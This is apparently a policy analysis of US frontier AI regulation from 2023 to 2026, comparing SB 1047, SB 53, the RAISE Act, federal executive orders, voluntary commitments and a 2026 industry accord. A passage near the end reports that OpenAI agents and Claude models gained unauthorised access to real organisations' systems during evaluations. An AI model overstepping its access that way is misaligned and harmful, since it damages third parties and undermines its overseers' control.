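
SB 1047 passed the legislature but never took effect, whereas SB 53 became law a year later. A disclosure law may also be easier to defend in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, but the working group notes that courts more readily uphold disclosure duties that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

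Legislatures do sometimes strengthen disclosure laws. California has amended its data breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats appeared. This precedent is limited, because the amendments widened a disclosure duty without turning it into another kind of duty.

The argument holds only if a stronger bill would have failed and passing the weaker one doesn't make a stronger law less likely later. The second condition is doubtful, because legislators may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and companies that have adapted to a light rule have a reason to defend it.

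Tobacco regulation shows the risk of starting with disclosure. In 1966 American regulators required a one-line notice on cigarette packets saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on every packet. Weaker federal rules also overrode the states' stronger efforts. The working group cites this history itself and draws a similar lesson from the early internet, whose designers left security weaknesses that later became very hard to remove. It warns that the opportunity to act on AI may not last either.

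Events since 2025 give the optimists some support. Newsom recommended compulsory independent testing two years after his veto, so signing a disclosure law evidently hadn't satisfied him. His recommendation is not law, though. A legislature serious about eventually requiring testing could write a review date into the disclosure law, or name an event that would trigger a testing duty. Anthropic's 2025 proposal called for periodic review of which developers it should cover, but set no date or event for moving beyond disclosure.

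### A first step or the end point

The working group and Anthropic both presented disclosure as a first step. The working group thought that published safety practices would help show whether further intervention was needed to reduce risk to an acceptable level. It would therefore support further intervention if disclosures, incidents or outside assessments showed that companies were leaving too much risk in place. It did not say what level of risk was acceptable, so two readers of the same disclosures could disagree about whether to intervene.

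In 2025 Anthropic likewise said that disclosures could show policymakers whether they needed to regulate further. Within a year it had changed its position. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which it published in June 2026, said that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI was advancing so quickly. The main example was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposed compulsory tests for four kinds of catastrophic risk, fines for developers that skipped them, and regular outside evaluation.

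Anthropic made this proposal while admitting that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It came to support a testing duty because the danger had grown, even though the agreed methods it was waiting for in 2025 were still not in place. Its earlier and later positions are consistent if a greater danger justifies a cruder test, but then the immaturity of testing was never a sufficient reason to wait.

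*A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), an article by seventeen researchers including Li and Bommasani, recommends that "highly committal policy" meet a high standard of evidence about the risks, but doesn't specify how high. Casper and colleagues called the article's milestones "unworkably vague" and objected that it did not disclose the business ties of five of the seventeen researchers. They worry more that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. Transformer noted that many people calling for "evidence-based" policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could be catastrophic.

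Some of the same researchers later put more weight on producing evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argued that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as follow it, and that governments should speed up this work when experts disagree.

People who see disclosure as the end point must believe that customers, investors and courts will act on what companies publish. They should change their minds if companies with poor published plans keep their customers and escape liability. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper and colleagues quote, is more sceptical of any new rules. He wanted to keep existing regulation until people understood AI's marginal risks, the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. The working group also recommends that policymakers focus on marginal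 risk, but it would require companies to release the information needed to estimate it. Under Casado's approach, the evidence would have to come from research that nobody is obliged to do.

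## The case for voluntary testing, and how voluntary commitments have fared

Supporters of disclosure rules still want a law, but others would prefer that no law, or at least no state law, require developers to test their models or hire auditors. Their objections differ. The Trump administration rejects compulsory licensing but wants officials to see powerful models early. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected to the audits in Illinois SB 315 because they cost money and departed from the framework that California and New York share. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, mainly wants a single set of national rules.

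### Small firms and untested auditors

Jeremy Kudon, the network's executive director, called the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few lawyers or none, according to Shaw Local. A rule that applies to both large and small companies favors the large ones, which can spread the cost of an audit over billions of dollars in revenue. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), similarly warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

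The Illinois bill mostly avoids this problem because it covers only developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. As long as that test stands, a startup without a lawyer doesn't have to pay for an audit. Kudon replied that small firms that adapt other companies' models could fall under the definition of a frontier model, and that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in an industry growing this fast. He may be right about growth, but a legislature can raise the threshold.

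A stronger objection concerns who would conduct the audits. John Curran, who leads the Republicans in the Illinois Senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could conduct audits and what an audit should include. TechNet, another industry group, still objected that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

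An accountant checks a company's books against detailed accounting rules. An auditor judging whether a plan for limiting biological risk is adequate has much less to check it against, so two competent auditors could easily disagree. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can drop an auditor whose methods turn out to be poor, but it can also drop one with good methods because it dislikes the conclusions.

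### Conflicting state rules

The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of frontier testing.

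The Illinois audit requirement doesn't strictly conflict with the California and New York rules, because a company can hire an auditor for Illinois and still publish its plans in the other two states. The more realistic problems are duplicated paperwork and uncertainty about what the next state will add. Kudon complained of this, saying that the three states were supposed to follow the same framework in the first year.

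This is a reasonable argument against fifty different testing laws. But a single federal law would solve the problem just as well as having none, so the argument supports national rules more than voluntary ones.

### China and the speed of change

On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models that would have set up only voluntary testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He evidently thought that even an optional review could slow American companies down.

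Competition with China is a better argument against rules that stop training than against a short test before release. If a developer released a major model every four months (an invented figure), a 90-day review would take up about three quarters of that interval, and a 30-day review about a quarter. If American models are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones, a 90-day delay could erase much of their lead. But a review before release mainly delays customers' access, because the developer can keep using the model internally and train the next one while officials run their tests.

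Anthropic objected in 2025 that law adjusts too slowly, and that objection is also an argument for voluntary testing. Under a voluntary agreement, a government laboratory and a developer can change the test between models without amending a regulation.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, mention a less familiar advantage of voluntary commitments, that companies can pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. A company has a reason to prefer tests that its model will pass if a bad result could block a release or end up in court. Without those legal consequences, its staff can look for the worst thing the model can do. This is probably the best argument for voluntary testing, because it applies even if legislators write the law well, but it assumes that companies do look and that they act on what they find.

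### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. The first was to have staff and outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour from their models, covering chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks among others. The companies meant to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Wang and colleagues explain that the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and any other model then available. A company could therefore release a weaker model without testing it and still meet its commitments. When eight more companies joined in September, the comparison changed to each company's own best model. Apple joined in July 2024.

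President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers above the 10²⁶ threshold tell the government about their training activities, how they protected their models, and the results of adversarial tests. It did not directly order developers to run those tests, and no test result would stop a release. People often say, wrongly, that the order made companies test their models, perhaps because it also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance for such tests. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) overstates the Biden-era arrangement by calling it a safety review, when it was a duty to disclose information to the government.

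Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Nobody revoked the companies' unenforceable 2023 commitments, so they formally outlasted the order's binding duty. This is evidence that executive orders are easy to undo more than that voluntary commitments last, since a president can't repeal a statute by signing a new order.

The White House later returned to the idea of seeing models early. In a draft order that Politico published in May 2026, it asked for access 90 days ahead. PPC Land cites a consultant who says Trump delayed signing the order after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the 2 June version reduced the period to a month.

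Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to measure a model's cyber capabilities and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The partners can get the model well before the public does. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology would not be covered.

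Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Mark Warner also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reported. Lawyers and lobbyists wondered how voluntary the order would stay. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed to how much machinery it created, and BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reported fears that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

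The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. They argued that sharing a framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers. If they are right, a voluntary system can also protect large companies from competition, because small developers may not be able to read its terms as they could read a statute.

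The accord that six companies signed on 29 September moved the emphasis from government access to self-policing. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord names no supervising agency, sets no penalties and doesn't specify what auditors must test. TechNet's complaint about Illinois also applies to the accord.

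The auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. Under the dates that the White House and the companies added in December, minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, CNA reports. The companies will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January.

| Question | 2023 commitments | Executive Order 14110 | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
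|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody in law; 16 companies promised | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | No developer | Nobody in law; six companies promised |
| What must they do? | Test internally and externally, among other things | Report training, security and test results | Nothing; they may offer access | Set up controls, auditors and board oversight |
| Before what event? | Public release | None; reporting was continuous | Release to trusted partners | Calendar dates set in December |
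| By what standard? | The company's choice | Federal guidance on testing | Classified cyber benchmark | Mostly still to come |
| Checked by whom? | Nobody | The Commerce Department, from reports | The NSA and other agencies | An auditor the company hires |
| With what consequence? | None in law | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | None in law | None in law |

### How far companies kept their promises

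Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight White House commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company did external adversarial testing and whether it reported its safety evaluations. They searched for evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024, accepting only what the company itself had made public. They scored a question as zero if they didn't find sufficient evidence.

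The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score in that area was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

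A company may have scored low because it did little or because it published little about what it did. Most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything, and companies have good security reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, and some of the other companies mostly don't develop models. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed what a company did. OpenAI might have run the same tests if the White House had never asked. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they changed after signing, which would help show whether the commitments had an effect.

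Signatories to the 2024 Seoul commitments promised more. They agreed to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. They were to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviewed them. This gives some support to people who worry about China, because a promise that American companies keep and Chinese companies ignore restrains only one side, but a binding American law would have the same weakness.

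Twelve companies did publish frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them against criteria adapted from risk management in industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are not directly comparable with the much higher White House scores, because Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had done what they promised, while Stelling and colleagues assessed the quality of the written plans.

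In the second study, an imaginary company that adopted every good practice already in use at any of the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be due to immature science, because some competitor had already worked out how to do better. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

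Both sets of scores are now dated, and later evidence is mixed. Five developers now let the government test unreleased models, which only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to do by the end of 2024. Six developers have promised external auditors. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assessed AI governance arrangements on six dimensions, rated voluntary commitments "failing" on four and "strained" on two. One reason it gave was that companies write the commitments themselves and can revise them alone.

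### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, made the best-known such revision. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

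Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful company wouldn't stop the others. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company would be less able to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, because if rivals release equally dangerous models a few months later, a pause would set Anthropic back a great deal and protect the public only for those months.

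The concern about rivals is also the best argument for a testing duty, which would bind them too. It therefore counts against relying on voluntary pauses, whether or not Anthropic's decision was right. Anthropic's new position also fits awkwardly with the Seoul commitments, in which it and the other signatories promised not to proceed if risks exceeded their thresholds and made no exception for competition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a commercial incentive to follow.

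Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that Anthropic changed its policy openly, and that leaving in place a promise it no longer expected to keep would have misled people. Other revisions are not disclosed. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of such changes to developers' frameworks, sorts each commitment by what it covers, including the scope of testing, the method and the role of outsiders, with a separate category for what the company must do after a given test result. Anthropic changed a commitment of this last kind. A company can keep all its tests and still weaken its policy a great deal by changing what it must do after a bad result.

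### What voluntary testing produced

Government access to unreleased models is the clearest success. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. CAISI said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The disclosure laws in California and New York don't give officials this kind of access. Meta, which signed the accord in September, wasn't among the five developers with agreements.

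Companies have also reported results that reflect badly on their products. Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI testified that three leading developers had said in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, Shaw Local reported. Some companies have acted on such findings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that several laboratories delayed or restricted releases after internal tests. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners such as banks and large technology companies. So the prediction that companies will avoid potentially embarrassing tests is too simple, at least for the leading ones.

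After OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had broken into other companies' systems during evaluations, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). The search is a good example of voluntary diligence, but the break-ins happened during the tests, in an environment that a third party ran. Testing can therefore do harm without standards for containing the model, and those standards need to cover outside testers as well as developers.

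In the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting in third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November, the evaluation organisation METR published an independent assessment (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026) of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, though no American law required such an assessment.

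It is hard to know how much of this record to credit to voluntary action. The May agreements came one day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory pre-release review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Negotiations must have started earlier, so those reports can't have caused the agreements by themselves. But a company that expects a mandate has a good reason to cooperate first, and since 2023 the large developers have nearly always had some bill or order to worry about. A better test would be whether they keep offering access when they expect no mandate.

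The testing also depends on CAISI, a government office with little protection. Tom's Hardware reports that its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. As of May 2026, Congress had not given CAISI permanent legal standing, so a president could close it as easily as Trump ended the reporting duty.

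## What California and New York removed between bill and law

The charge that legislators diluted AI safety law depends on whether their bills contained a binding testing duty. California's SB 1047 did, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contained no testing duty even in its stronger July 2025 version. Before the bill reached him, legislators removed a future audit requirement and much of the detail about tests, and cut most of the maximum fine. The charge fits New York better, because the legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and Governor Hochul negotiated its removal when she signed the bill.

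### The testing duty in SB 1047

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to the governor applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and to some large modifications of such models. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which mainly covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or criminal acts by a model under little human supervision.

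Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety protocol. The protocol had to identify a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the developer had to follow the protocol as written.

A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model, or used it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. It had to:

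- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm
- record the tests and results, as far as reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place
- take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it

If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

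This was a testing duty because developers had to examine their models even if they would rather not. It was a loose duty, though. The developer chose the method and had to consider guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but no official set a test or a pass mark. The state did not approve models in advance, and the developer could send its first statement of compliance to the Attorney General up to 30 days after the model went into use.

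Zvi Mowshowitz read the bill as mainly requiring companies to write, publish and follow their own protocols, and he was right about its method. But a company could also have broken the bill by skipping the assessment, or by releasing a model that was still too dangerous after following its protocol. If companies only had to publish and follow a plan, neither would be a violation unless the plan ruled it out.

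A company would also have had to complete the assessment before using a new model internally, for example to write software for its own staff, even if no customer ever used the model.

Much of the bill depended on "reasonable care", which a court would have had to judge. The court could consider, among other factors, whether the developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. Casper and colleagues recommended something similar the following year.

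From 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked each year whether the developer was complying, but would not have had to repeat the tests.

The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million training run. But the Attorney General could seek these fines only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped the assessment without causing such harm or danger would more likely have faced a court order.

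### How SB 1047 changed before it passed

California legislators weakened SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. The 5 June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows both the old and new wording of its testing standard. The old wording required a developer's protocol to identify test results that would "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability. The June amendments changed this to results that gave "reasonable assurance", and specified that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. The final bill required only that the testing procedure take "reasonable care to evaluate" the risk.

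The earlier standards concern what the tests show, while the final one concerns how carefully the developer tests. A company that spent months on a biological evaluation and got ambiguous results would have struggled to claim reasonable assurance, but could fairly claim reasonable care. The ban on release would still have applied if the ambiguity left an unreasonable risk.

The final bill also weakened other parts of the June draft. The draft required developers to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury, while the final bill required a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. Developers had to "consider" official guidance instead of implementing it. The draft prohibited them from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but the final bill's ban covered only use and release. The final bill also replaced a planned Frontier Model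 Division, which would have reviewed the certifications, with a nine-member board whose main power was to approve regulations.

The bill became stricter about third-party audits. The June draft called for them only "as appropriate", but the final text required one every year.

### SB 53 in July and September 2025

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial intelligence models*. Senator Wiener added the duties for AI developers only in July, after the Senate's unanimous vote. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that he ended one social media message announcing the amendments with "No liability". The amended bill would require developers to publish their safety protocols, but would not make them liable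 for releasing a model that caused critical harm.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), states that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they assessed and limited catastrophic risks. A developer that ran no tests could comply by saying so, as long as it followed whatever protocol it had published. The analysis describes the bill before its opponents won their largest concessions, so a testing mandate can't be among the things SB 53 lost.

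The committee then made the bill stronger. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers would define their own protocols and make them public, "and then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). With Wiener's agreement, the committee added annual audits of whether developers followed those protocols. The audits would start in 2030 to give a new AI auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have to publish the capability thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain thresholds. To spare startups, the committee limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

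Most of these additions were later cut. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025), lists the cuts and says they were made "to address opposition concerns".

The amended bill dropped the audit requirement. Companies would have paid nothing for audits until 2030, so the objection can't have been to an immediate cost. The California Report, which the bill was supposed to implement, had called third-party assessment essential, so the deletion also moved the bill further from the report.

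The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million in the July version to $500 million in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text that Newsom signed. A company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold would have had all the duties under the July version. Under the signed text, it must report serious incidents and publish a short account of each model, covering things like its release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or any risk assessment. The clause that sets the fines names only large frontier developers, so it's unclear what would happen if this company ignored even those duties. A laboratory funded mainly by investors could stay below the revenue threshold for years while training very powerful models.

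**The Attorney General's power over definitions.** The July version of California's bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation every year. The signed law instead has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, California will need a new statute to adjust the threshold. Even under the July version, the Attorney General would have needed the legislature's approval to add less well-resourced developers or developers well behind the frontier.

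SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down. The July amendments to SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could. The signed version of SB 53 doesn't mention shutdown.

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident also changed, which may matter more. The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, but the signed law requires a report only if the access results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model, that clause would not require the developer to tell the state until someone was hurt or killed as a result.

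The July text would have required each company to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail", to say how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments, and to explain why it released any model that posed a catastrophic risk. The signed law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" defining and assessing its thresholds, and to summarize its assessments and their results. These changes reduced disclosure, which weakens the argument that published practice will show regulators which tests work, because summaries are much harder to compare across companies than detailed descriptions of procedures.

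The July version of the bill would have barred developers from using contracts to keep outside model testers from reporting concerns about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. The final whistleblower section covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

California's bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The law instead requires them to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

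The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is at most 1% of the cost of any training run that SB 1047 would have covered. But unlike SB 1047's fines, the penalty doesn't depend on harm or imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek it from a large developer that publishes nothing, makes a false statement about its framework or doesn't follow the framework.

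The signed law defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the July text in one way and more narrowly in another. It lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. But the July text covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, while the signed law covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Under that wording, a model that helped a human hacker cause billions of dollars in damage would fall outside the definition. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

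The signed law also requires large developers to "comply with" their frameworks. The committee's July summary of the bill mentioned only duties to write, implement and publish them. "Comply with" may add little to "implement", but it makes it easier to argue that a company broke the law by departing from its framework.

The September analysis is better evidence of industry influence than anything available for New York, because a legislative committee explained in writing why the bill had changed. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The analysis doesn't record which group asked for which change.

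### The RAISE Act and its chapter amendments

The RAISE Act passed the New York legislature in June 2025 as a short, strict bill. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. According to *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data and technology policy, they had to maintain a safety and security protocol and could not deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentages would have produced for a $100 million training run.

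The ban on deployment came close to requiring testing. A company could hardly have shown that a model's risk was reasonable without assessing it, so a careful company would have tested. But a company that released a harmless model without testing would not have broken the ban, though the rest of the bill would still have applied. SB 1047, by contrast, made failure to assess a violation in itself.

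Hochul then had until the end of the year to act. A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can agree to sign it if legislative leaders promise to change it afterwards. She signs the original text, the legislature passes a second bill containing the changes, and she signs that too. Lawyers call the changes chapter amendments, because each signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

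The procedure gives the governor leverage, because sponsors who refuse her terms risk losing the whole bill. It also makes the record confusing. The text Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 was formally the June bill, and the agreed changes were in a separate bill, A 9449, which she signed in March 2026. Anyone who reads only the first bill will find a release ban that the second one removed.

Hochul first proposed replacing the bill with California's law, but the sponsors got better terms. The amended act takes most of its definitions from SB 53, including the $500 million revenue line, and has no release ban. The maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. The act keeps the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which starts when the developer reasonably believes one has occurred. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, unless people are in imminent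 danger.

The amendments also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Neither the June bill nor SB 53 had such an office. It can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York can extend its disclosure duties without a new statute. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership, addresses and contacts with the department and pay fees towards the cost of the program. The final act no longer keeps a model off the market for being dangerous, but a developer that doesn't file the statement can't lawfully operate a frontier model in New York and may owe up to $1,000 a day.

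Some of the changes made the act broader or more demanding. The June bill counted a harm only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's conduct, that conduct was a substantial factor, and nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm. The amendments replaced these conditions with California's definition of catastrophic risk. They also required a public report for each new model and specified more precisely what a developer's framework must contain. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the June bill's protocol less prescriptive than the final act's framework. The final act requires developers to write more than the June bill did, but it drops the bill's ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous.

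### The two states compared

The July 2025 column for SB 53 includes the committee's amendments, and the last column follows the December agreement. Hochul initially proposed replacing the RAISE Act with California's law, so the column for SB 53 as signed also shows roughly what she asked for.

| Question | SB 1047, final (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
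|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Much as in SB 53 as signed |
| What must they do? | Assess each model; keep a protocol and a shutdown ability; withhold models with unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a protocol; publish test procedures and results | Publish and follow a framework; publish summaries of assessments | Keep a protocol; withhold models with unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and summaries of assessments; register with the state |
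| Before what event? | Training, then any use beyond training and evaluation | Release | Release | Release | Release; operating in New York, for registration |
| By what standard? | Reasonable care; no unreasonable risk | The developer's own protocol | The developer's own framework | No unreasonable risk | The developer's own framework |
| Checked by whom? | A yearly outside auditor; the Attorney General | The Attorney General; an outside auditor from 2030 | The Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | The Attorney General | The Attorney General; a new state office |
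| With what consequence? | No release; up to 10% or 30% of computing cost if there is harm or imminent danger | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million per violation | No release; up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The fourth row shows the most important change. Both SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would have held developers to a standard they did not write themselves, though it was only the word "unreasonable". Neither of the laws now in force or signed sets such a standard for how dangerous a model may be. A court can ask whether the company published a proper framework, followed it and described it honestly, but not whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

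### Mandates that the bills did not contain

Opponents, and sometimes neutral observers, said these bills contained requirements that were not in the text. The absence of those requirements from the final laws doesn't count as dilution.

As a bill, the RAISE Act covered only critical harms that were a probable consequence of the developer's own activities. The AI Alliance objected that no developer can foresee every harm its product might do, but the bill didn't require that. A better objection would have been that "unreasonable risk" is hard to measure for a new technology, so a company could test in good faith and still not know whether it was allowed to release its model.

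The shutdown clause in SB 1047 also had a worse reputation than its final wording deserved. Critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded to their own computers, but the final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the operation of copies the developer controlled. Developers of open models had more reason to worry about the clause requiring reasonable care to prevent modified versions of their models from causing critical harm.

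The same explainer describes the ban in the June version of the RAISE Act under the heading "Strict Liability". Strict liability usually means that a company is responsible for harm however careful it was. A ban on "unreasonable" risk is different because a developer can argue that the risk was reasonable.

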